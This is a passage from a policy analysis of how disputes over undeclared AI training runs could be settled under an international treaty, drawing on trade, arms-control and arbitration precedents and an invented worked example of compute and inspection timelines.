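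Some employees can see training runs that are hidden from the public. An engineer might know that a company had split one run across several sites, or had given inspectors the wrong logs. The MIRI draft offers such whistleblowers asylum, but it doesn't let them start a case. Under a procedure like that of the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, they could at least require someone to examine their evidence. That committee can keep a complainant's name confidential, and an AI version would certainly need to be able to do the same.

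Public complaints would fall unevenly on the parties, however. Britain has drawn more complaints under the Aarhus Convention than almost any other country, which probably reflects its many active environmental groups more than its environmental record. American engineers could complain about American laboratories at some risk to their careers, while Chinese engineers who sent data centre logs to a foreign committee would risk prison. The United States would therefore have good reason to object to public complaints. Letting the committee open inquiries on its own initiative would reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

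### The labour procedure for a single factory

The closest precedent for a dispute about one data centre comes from the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020. Its rapid response labour mechanism deals with individual workplaces where workers cannot freely choose a union or bargain collectively. Workers can't bring a case themselves, but they can petition a government to bring one. A case from the United States against a Mexican factory runs as follows:

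1. Anyone may send a petition, and an American government committee has 30 days to decide whether it contains enough credible evidence.
2. If it does, the United States asks Mexico to review the factory. Mexico has 10 days to say whether it will and 45 days from the request to finish. Meanwhile the United States can delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods.
3. If the two governments disagree about the result, the United States can ask for a panel of three. The panel may ask to visit the factory, and Mexico has seven business days to answer.
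4. The panel should visit within 30 days of its request and decide within another 30.
5. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can remove the factory's tariff benefits or impose penalties on its goods. For repeat offenders it can refuse the goods entirely.

The Tridonex car-parts plant in Matamoros was one of the first cases. Unions and a campaign group filed a petition on 10 May 2021, saying the plant had dismissed workers for supporting an independent union. The United States asked for a review on 9 June. The case ended without going to a panel on 10 August, when the company agreed to give severance and back pay worth about $600,000 to at least 154 dismissed workers.

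By the start of 2025 the United States had used the mechanism against Mexican workplaces more than 30 times, and nearly all these cases ended in a settlement or another form of correction. The United States requested the first panel, over the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, in August 2023. The panel took until April 2024, far longer than the timetable suggests, to decide that it had no jurisdiction, because the strike at the mine had begun in 2007 and came under an older Mexican labour law. An AI treaty would have a similar problem with a training run that started before the treaty entered into force, and should specify which rules apply.

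Much of this design would transfer well. A technician's petition could lead to an inspection of one building and a penalty for its operator alone, which two governments might find easier to settle than an accusation against the whole country. The government that receives the petition also filters out weak complaints, but it might reject strong ones too if it wanted a favour from the accused state. A petitioner should therefore be able to take a rejected petition to the inspectorate.

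The mechanism's force comes from access to the American market, which is harder to copy in an AI treaty. A Mexican car-parts factory might have to close if it lost its American customers, but a Chinese data centre that served Chinese users would have no exports to lose. The treaty would have to threaten to withhold something the operator needed, such as new chips or maintenance, and that threat would weaken as China supplied more of these itself.

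The mechanism also favours the United States, which can start a case over a wide range of Mexican workplaces. Mexico can start one against an American workplace only if that workplace is already subject to an order from the US labour board. Mexico accepted this to keep its trade agreement, but China wouldn't accept inspections on such terms.

### Companies

Companies would hold most of the evidence in a verification dispute and bear many of the consequences of a ruling, but they would not be parties to the treaty. If an inspectorate wrongly concluded that a data centre had hosted a forbidden run, the operator might be the only one with the records to disprove it. Its own government might prefer to leave the finding unchallenged and let the company suffer for it rather than quarrel with a powerful rival.

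Companies today bring international claims against states mainly through investor arbitration. Thousands of investment treaties promise foreign investors fair treatment and compensation if the host state takes their property. Many let investors sue the host state before arbitrators without help from their own government. The award binds both sides, and an investor that wins can usually enforce it against the state's commercial assets in other countries.

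Arbitrators in these cases have examined claims of national security, and two tribunals reached different conclusions about the same decision by India. In 2011 India cancelled a contract giving the company Devas the use of satellite capacity, partly because it wanted the frequencies for its armed forces. Investors from Mauritius and the German company Deutsche Telekom, all shareholders in Devas, sued under different treaties. In 2016 the first tribunal held that security justified taking 60% of the frequencies and that India owed compensation for the rest. In 2017 the second rejected India's security defence altogether, and India had to pay under both rulings.

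Investor arbitration wouldn't work for verification disputes. A company can use it only against a foreign host government, so an American laboratory couldn't challenge the US government, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. The usual remedy is money, so a tribunal would be unlikely to order inspectors to return or a training run to stop. The arbitrators would also apply the investment treaty, and might give no weight to whether the AI treaty required the host state to act.

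Claims by foreign investors could undermine an AI treaty. If a state closed a foreign-owned data centre because inspectors had found a violation, the owner could sue the state for the value of the site. A poor state might then prefer breaking the AI treaty to paying the owner. The treaty's drafters could bar claims over measures that an inspectorate had ordered. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, similarly lets governments bar investors' claims over tobacco control measures.

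Governments included that clause after Philip Morris sued Australia over plain cigarette packaging. The company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary, which could sue under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse because the company already expected the dispute when it reorganised. An AI company could try the same, or encourage a friendly government to sue for it. Myanmar similarly argued at the ICJ that the real applicant in The Gambia's case against it was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which could not sue in its own name. The Court rejected this argument and found no abuse. Sun (2022), in *ICJ dismisses the preliminary objections over The Gambia's claims*, notes that investment tribunals often look to the Court's case law.

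Companies with full standing could use it to delay verification. A laboratory with good lawyers could contest every request for its logs until the training run was over. A narrower right would be enough. Companies could submit evidence, ask the inspectorate to protect trade secrets, and appeal against an order to close a site, though the order would stay in force during the appeal. There is a precedent in the law of the sea, where a company with a contract to mine the international seabed can sue the authority that issued the contract but can't bring a case about any other part of the treaty.

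### Russia's complaint about biological weapons

A wide right to complain also opens the procedure to false complaints. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of helping Ukraine develop biological weapons in its public health laboratories. The United States had funded many of these laboratories for years under a programme to secure dangerous pathogens. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

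The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. In 2022 Russia began with Article V, under which parties consult one another, and obtained a formal meeting in Geneva in August and September. It was only the second such meeting in the convention's history, and the parties could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, which lets any party complain to the UN Security Council. It submitted about 310 pages and a draft resolution to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

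An evidence threshold would have stopped this complaint only if someone independent had applied it. Article VI already requires a complainant to include "all possible evidence", and Russia supplied many documents. One was an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes, which shows that someone had the idea but not that anyone built the drone or used it in Ukraine. A useful threshold would require evidence of a particular breach at a particular place. For AI, that might mean a named site, an approximate date and some reason to think the run exceeded the cap.

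A screening panel of three technical experts could apply such a test within a few days. In Russia's case, it would probably have rejected the mosquito claim and asked for more information about the laboratories. Russia would have called the experts biased, as it did the MH17 investigators, but the ten governments that abstained would have had an independent opinion to consider. A panel might reject a true complaint because the accuser couldn't reveal its source, so it should be able to hear intelligence in private and reopen a rejected complaint when new evidence appears.

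Making the losing state pay for the investigation would have been a poor way to screen out unfounded complaints. The expense would not have deterred a government already spending heavily on a war, but it might have deterred The Gambia, whose complaint turned out to be justified. Suspending a state's right to complain after several of its complaints are rejected would be fairer, because it would affect rich and poor states equally.

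Filters can't stop governments from using complaints politically. Russia had publicised its accusations months before it went to the Security Council, partly to justify the invasion, and when the Council voted against an investigation, Russia could say that the West had blocked it. A government planning to sabotage a rival's data centre might also file a complaint first to justify the attack. Prompt access for neutral inspectors would do more to expose a false accusation than voting against an investigation, although in Ukraine the war would have made any visit dangerous. The commission Russia proposed would not have been neutral, because it would have consisted of the Security Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States.

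## One disputed training run under each procedure

In this invented dispute, a treaty requires its parties to declare any AI training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is about 25 times the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. State A suspects an undeclared run at a data centre in State B. State B replies that the site trains nothing and only runs existing models to answer users' requests.

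The site has 50,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, but averages only about 40% of that because it is often idle while data arrives.

- 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

More chips shorten the run in proportion, as long as the operator can keep them equally busy.

| Chips | Length of the run |
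|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 14 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days |

This example assumes A complains on the day the run begins. That makes every procedure look faster than it would be in practice, because A would probably need weeks to notice the run and more time to decide how to respond.

### Which procedures finish before day 58

At the WTO, A could normally ask for a panel only 60 days after requesting talks, when the run would already be over. The panel would then have about six months to report. Even an urgent case takes 20 days of talks and 90 days before the panel. B could then stop the finding from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

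Under nuclear safeguards, the agency's Board could demand urgent access within days, but nothing obliges it to hurry.

The Iran deal's access rules would get inspectors into the site by day 24. Its wider complaint procedure would bring sanctions back on day 65, a week after the run ended.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, B would have to admit inspectors within 120 hours of the notice. They normally have up to 84 hours at the site and 30 days to complete their final report, which makes about 39 days in all.

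In a two-country commission, A could ask about the site and B could repeat its denial indefinitely.

The MIRI draft would ban a run this large, so only its dispute procedure is relevant here. If the United States and China agreed to an inspection on day 6, inspectors would be on site by day 7, but B could refuse if it were one of those two countries.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | Days to a finding | What binds | Remedy |
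|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Any member | B, by appealing while there are no appeal judges | At least 240, or 110 if urgent | The panel's report, once adopted | Order to comply, then trade retaliation |
| Nuclear safeguards | The inspectorate or its Board | A majority of the Board; later, a veto at the Security Council | No deadline; 22 months and about six years in the Iranian cases | B's duty to accept safeguards | Report to the Security Council |
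| Iran deal: access | The inspectorate | Four of the eight participants | 24 to access; no deadline for a finding | Nothing in law | The wider complaint |
| Iran deal: complaint | Any participant | The Security Council, if nine members vote to keep sanctions lifted and nobody vetoes | 65 to sanctions; no finding needed | The returned UN sanctions | UN sanctions |
| Chemical weapons | Any party | 31 of 41 Council members for the inspection; 14 for a finding of breach | About 39 to the inspectors' report; no deadline for the Council | B's duty to admit inspectors | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |
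| Two-country commission | Either government | Either government | No deadline; six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar | Nothing | Withdrawal |
| MIRI draft | Any party | The United States or China | No deadline; B must reply in 5 | Orders on monitoring and hardware | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, possibly force |

Only the chemical weapons procedure has deadlines that would require an independent report before day 58. With 100,000 chips, the run would end on day 29, ten days before the report, although inspectors would have seen it under way. With 500,000 chips, inspectors would have less than a day to observe the run before it ended.

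If inspectors arrived at the end of day 5, the site could have performed only about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 9% of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. B could truthfully say that it had not exceeded the threshold and promise to stop in time. The treaty should therefore require B to declare a run of the planned size before starting it. Inspectors could then look for evidence of the plan in the training code and the quantity of data prepared for the run, without waiting for the total to exceed the threshold.

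If B refused all inspectors, the outcome would depend on which nuclear precedent the treaty followed. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes the checks that international inspectors make inside a state from those that rival states make on each other, and notes that writers on AI often mix the two. Under international safeguards, refusing inspection is itself non-compliance. Under an agreement between rivals, each party judges whether the conduct it has observed fits the agreed limits. If that agreement gave A no right to inspect, B's refusal would not breach it, and A would have only its satellite images to judge by.

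### Why B could contest the evidence

Inspectors who arrived in time might still disagree about what the chips were doing. A site's power use tends to stay high and steady during training, but to rise and fall with users' working day when the site is serving them. But B might also keep power use steady by processing large batches of documents for businesses overnight, or vary it to disguise a training run. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify what a determined state is running from measures such as power use, but expect it to be easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

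Traffic between chips is more revealing, because training with current methods requires chips to exchange far more data than serving does. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large runs. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the rest of the site. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the data needed to train one model across many groups. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. If B had installed such limits before the dispute, A would have had much less reason to suspect B.

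B may also have an honest reason to keep inspectors out. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a US online defence journal, examines a nearly identical case, in which the United States and China agree to declare training runs above a set size. To check a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts would also reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

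The article proposes letting B verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture that this can work against a state adversary. Even a narrow record could reveal more later, because a rival could store it, combine it with power data and hiring records, and analyse it with better AI than exists today. Even an innocent state therefore has a reason to refuse an inspection, which makes B's refusal weaker evidence of guilt.

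The remaining source of dispute is false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the parties have 200 large data centres and two of them are hiding runs. A monitoring system that detects 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites will flag, on average, 1.8 sites with hidden runs and 9.9 compliant ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. If a second check of the same quality were fully independent of the first, about 77% of the sites flagged by both would have hidden runs. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, since unusual but legal work could trigger false alarms in both.

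A government that plans for the worst will be tempted to treat each alarm as a hidden run. Engineers can't decide alone how much doubt is acceptable. According to the War on the Rocks article, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty should set its standard of proof before any state is accused, because any standard proposed afterwards will seem to favor one side.

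### What comparisons across treaties can show

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They gathered 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. Those 82 covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what governments intended.

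In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman compare complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement mechanisms in treaties on other subjects. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, were associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such mechanisms.

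That advice is stronger than the evidence. Governments choose which treaties include penalties, and they may choose the ones they already intend to obey. Poirier and Hoffman also concede that many of the treaties without a measured effect may simply lack rigorous studies. Their review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

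The study provides even less evidence about binding findings, since none of its four categories separates them from advisory ones. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new members, two of the largest intended effects the team found on social outcomes. Until 1995, a government that lost a case under that agreement could block the ruling, so this result fits poorly with the idea that binding rulings explain the success of trade treaties.

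In *The Continent of International Law* (2020), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studies a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half of them have a clause on settling disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang's higher figure of 75% covers only multilateral treaties, whereas Koremenos's sample includes agreements between two states.

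Koremenos argues that governments fit dispute settlement clauses to the problem they face. States that adopt a common technical standard may argue over which one to choose, but afterwards they have little reason to depart from it. When each state would gain by cheating while the others comply, all of them can benefit from an outsider who settles disputes and sets punishments. A limit on training creates this incentive to cheat, so her theory predicts a strong procedure. It also predicts that powerful states will demand special rights in that procedure, like those the MIRI draft gives the United States and China.

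Her sample can show how often governments accept such clauses and for which problems, but not whether the clauses made states comply. A state that expects compliance problems may insist on a clause and still have those problems.

### The award that China rejected

The South China Sea arbitration is an example of a binding finding against a great power that refused to take part. The Philippines began the case on 22 January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China had accepted compulsory procedures when it joined the convention, with some exceptions, but it rejected this case and appointed no arbitrator. The convention lets a case continue without the accused state if the tribunal is satisfied that the claim is well founded.

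On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines. They found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that its island-building had severely damaged coral reefs. The award was final and binding on both states. China called the award null and void and has kept its artificial islands. Later in 2016 China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, but only after a new Philippine president had sought better relations. It has since driven many of them away.

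The case took 1,267 days, long enough for about 22 consecutive runs like B's, but two parts of it are still useful for AI. The arbitrators appointed their own coral experts, who relied partly on satellite images, so China could not prevent a finding of fact by staying away. China had also excluded military activities from the tribunal's jurisdiction. The arbitrators therefore declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese ships and Philippine marines, but they ruled on the island-building because China had repeatedly described it as civilian. If B says publicly that its data centre serves ordinary users, it would likewise find it hard to claim later that the site is a military secret.

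A single case can't show how often great powers defy awards, or what China would have done without this award. China kept the reefs, but the Philippines gained a legal position that other governments could cite.

### What a binding finding would add

The main argument for binding findings is that they make promises more credible. If B knows that a tribunal can formally declare it a violator, it has more to lose by cheating, and A has more reason to believe its promise. Guzman accepts this in *The Cost of Credibility*, but argues that compulsory clauses are the exception because they impose a joint loss on the parties when one of them breaks the agreement. A fine paid to A would only move money between the two states, but if B loses its reputation and A loses a partner that might have returned to compliance, both are worse off. Governments therefore weigh the extra compliance they expect against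 this loss when violations happen anyway.

By this reasoning, a binding procedure suits an AI treaty better than most other treaties if detection is good. The parties would gain a great deal from preventing an undeclared run, and they would rarely suffer the joint loss if most governments complied. If detection were poor, they would suffer it often, sometimes for no benefit because the accused state was innocent.

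Binding findings also protect weaker states, including those that are accused. Suppose A is a great power considering sabotage against B's data centre, and inspectors conclude that the site only serves existing models. A binding conclusion would remove A's legal excuse, while A could answer an advisory one by claiming that its own intelligence is better. The protection is partial, since a government willing to bomb a data centre may also be willing to defy a ruling. But allies asked to lend an airfield would find it harder to say that the facts were unclear.

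### Why governments might prefer advice

The usual argument for advisory findings is that more states will join an agreement that uses them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a state to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. He assumes that the parties can't switch off one another's chips, in which case a violation mainly harms the violator's reputation. If so, the legal force of a finding may matter less than whether other governments believe it. An advisory report from trusted inspectors could then hurt B more than a binding award from a tribunal that half the world considered biased.

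The argument for a soft procedure is weaker if the states it attracts are the ones that intend to ignore it. A state that hides its training runs may do more harm inside the treaty than outside, particularly if membership gives it access to chips.

Supporters of advisory findings also say they are faster because they don't require a court's full procedure, but the invented case offers limited support for this. The chemical weapons inspectors' report is advisory and takes about 39 days, but it is quick because B has a binding duty to open the site and the inspection goes ahead by default. The two-country commission's findings are also non-binding, and its process has no end date. A state has more reason to delay when the result will bind it, so deadlines in a binding procedure must be harder to evade.

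The best argument for advisory findings is that they limit the harm from a mistake. If inspectors wrongly decide that B is training a model and a binding order closes the site, hospitals and businesses that depend on it could lose service. If the finding is only advisory, B can respond publicly and keep the site running while experts look again. But if B is in fact training a model, it could finish the run during that second look. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the rate of false alarms. If five of every six alarms are false, an alarm alone should not lead to a closure order. The case for advisory findings is much weaker once inspectors have examined the site and its code.

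### Binding on the facts, advisory on the remedy

A middle design would bind the disputing states to the findings of fact but leave the response to negotiation. The Law of the Sea Convention already contains one. Annex VIII provides for five-member tribunals, preferably of experts, for disputes over fisheries, the marine environment, scientific research and navigation. Under Article 5 of the annex, the disputing states can agree to have such a tribunal establish the facts, and its findings are conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise. If all of them ask, the tribunal can also make recommendations, which are not binding and serve only as a basis for the states to review the dispute.

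This procedure would not help A if it were copied unchanged. B would have to agree to the inquiry, and a state hiding a run won't. If B refused to name any experts, appointing them could take 74 days: 30 days for B to choose, up to 14 for A to ask the UN Secretary-General to step in, and 30 for the Secretary-General to act. The run would be over before the tribunal had its members. States appear never to have used Annex VIII, so there is no practice to learn from.

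An AI treaty could correct both faults by letting any party start the inquiry and drawing five experts by lot from a standing pool. A possible timetable, also invented, would be:

1. On day 0, A complains and B must preserve its logs.
2. By day 2, the treaty's staff draw the panel.
3. By day 5, the panel is inside the site.
4. By day 20, B receives a draft report and has two days to correct errors.
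5. By day 25, the panel publishes its findings, with B's secrets removed.

This would be fast enough for a run on 50,000 or 100,000 chips, but not on 200,000.

The harder test is whether experts can keep to facts. Suppose they find that B is improving a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces practice answers, a scoring system rates them, and the operator adjusts the model to favour the better ones. B's plan calls for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to adjust the model and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce the practice answers, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the threshold. But producing answers is the same kind of computation as serving users, so B could argue that only the adjustment counts as training.

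No measurement can settle that argument. The definition by Scher and colleagues expressly includes reinforcement learning, which favours counting both parts, while a treaty that used only the word "training" would leave the question open. The experts should report the two figures separately and leave the legal question to a court or to the parties. Binding findings of fact would still have narrowed the dispute a great deal, because B could no longer deny that the site was training a model and A could no longer claim that the run was ten times larger.

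The panel must also be free to report that it can't tell. Otherwise it would face pressure to turn a suspicion into a conclusive finding. Even when it can't tell, it could make binding findings on narrower facts, for instance that B had withheld logs for 12 of the days in question. Because an error in a conclusive finding could damage a state's reputation for years, either side should be able to reopen the findings if important new evidence appears.

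The design's weakness is that its remedy is only advisory. On day 25 the parties could recommend that B stop, but B could still finish the run on day 58 and keep the model. A and its allies would then have an agreed factual basis for restricting chip sales to B. This might be tolerable when the treaty only requires a declaration, since the main harm is that A was not warned. It would be much less tolerable if the treaty banned the run because the resulting model could be catastrophic.

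A binding interim order would reduce the problem without closing the site. The panel could require B to slow the connections between groups of chips until the report was ready, as Scher and Thiergart suggest doing in advance. B could largely continue serving models, but it could not train one large model across the site. If B had told the truth, it should lose little, and A could be made to pay for any loss. The limit would have to be loose enough for the models B actually serves, because a very large model may need more than 128 chips to answer a single request.
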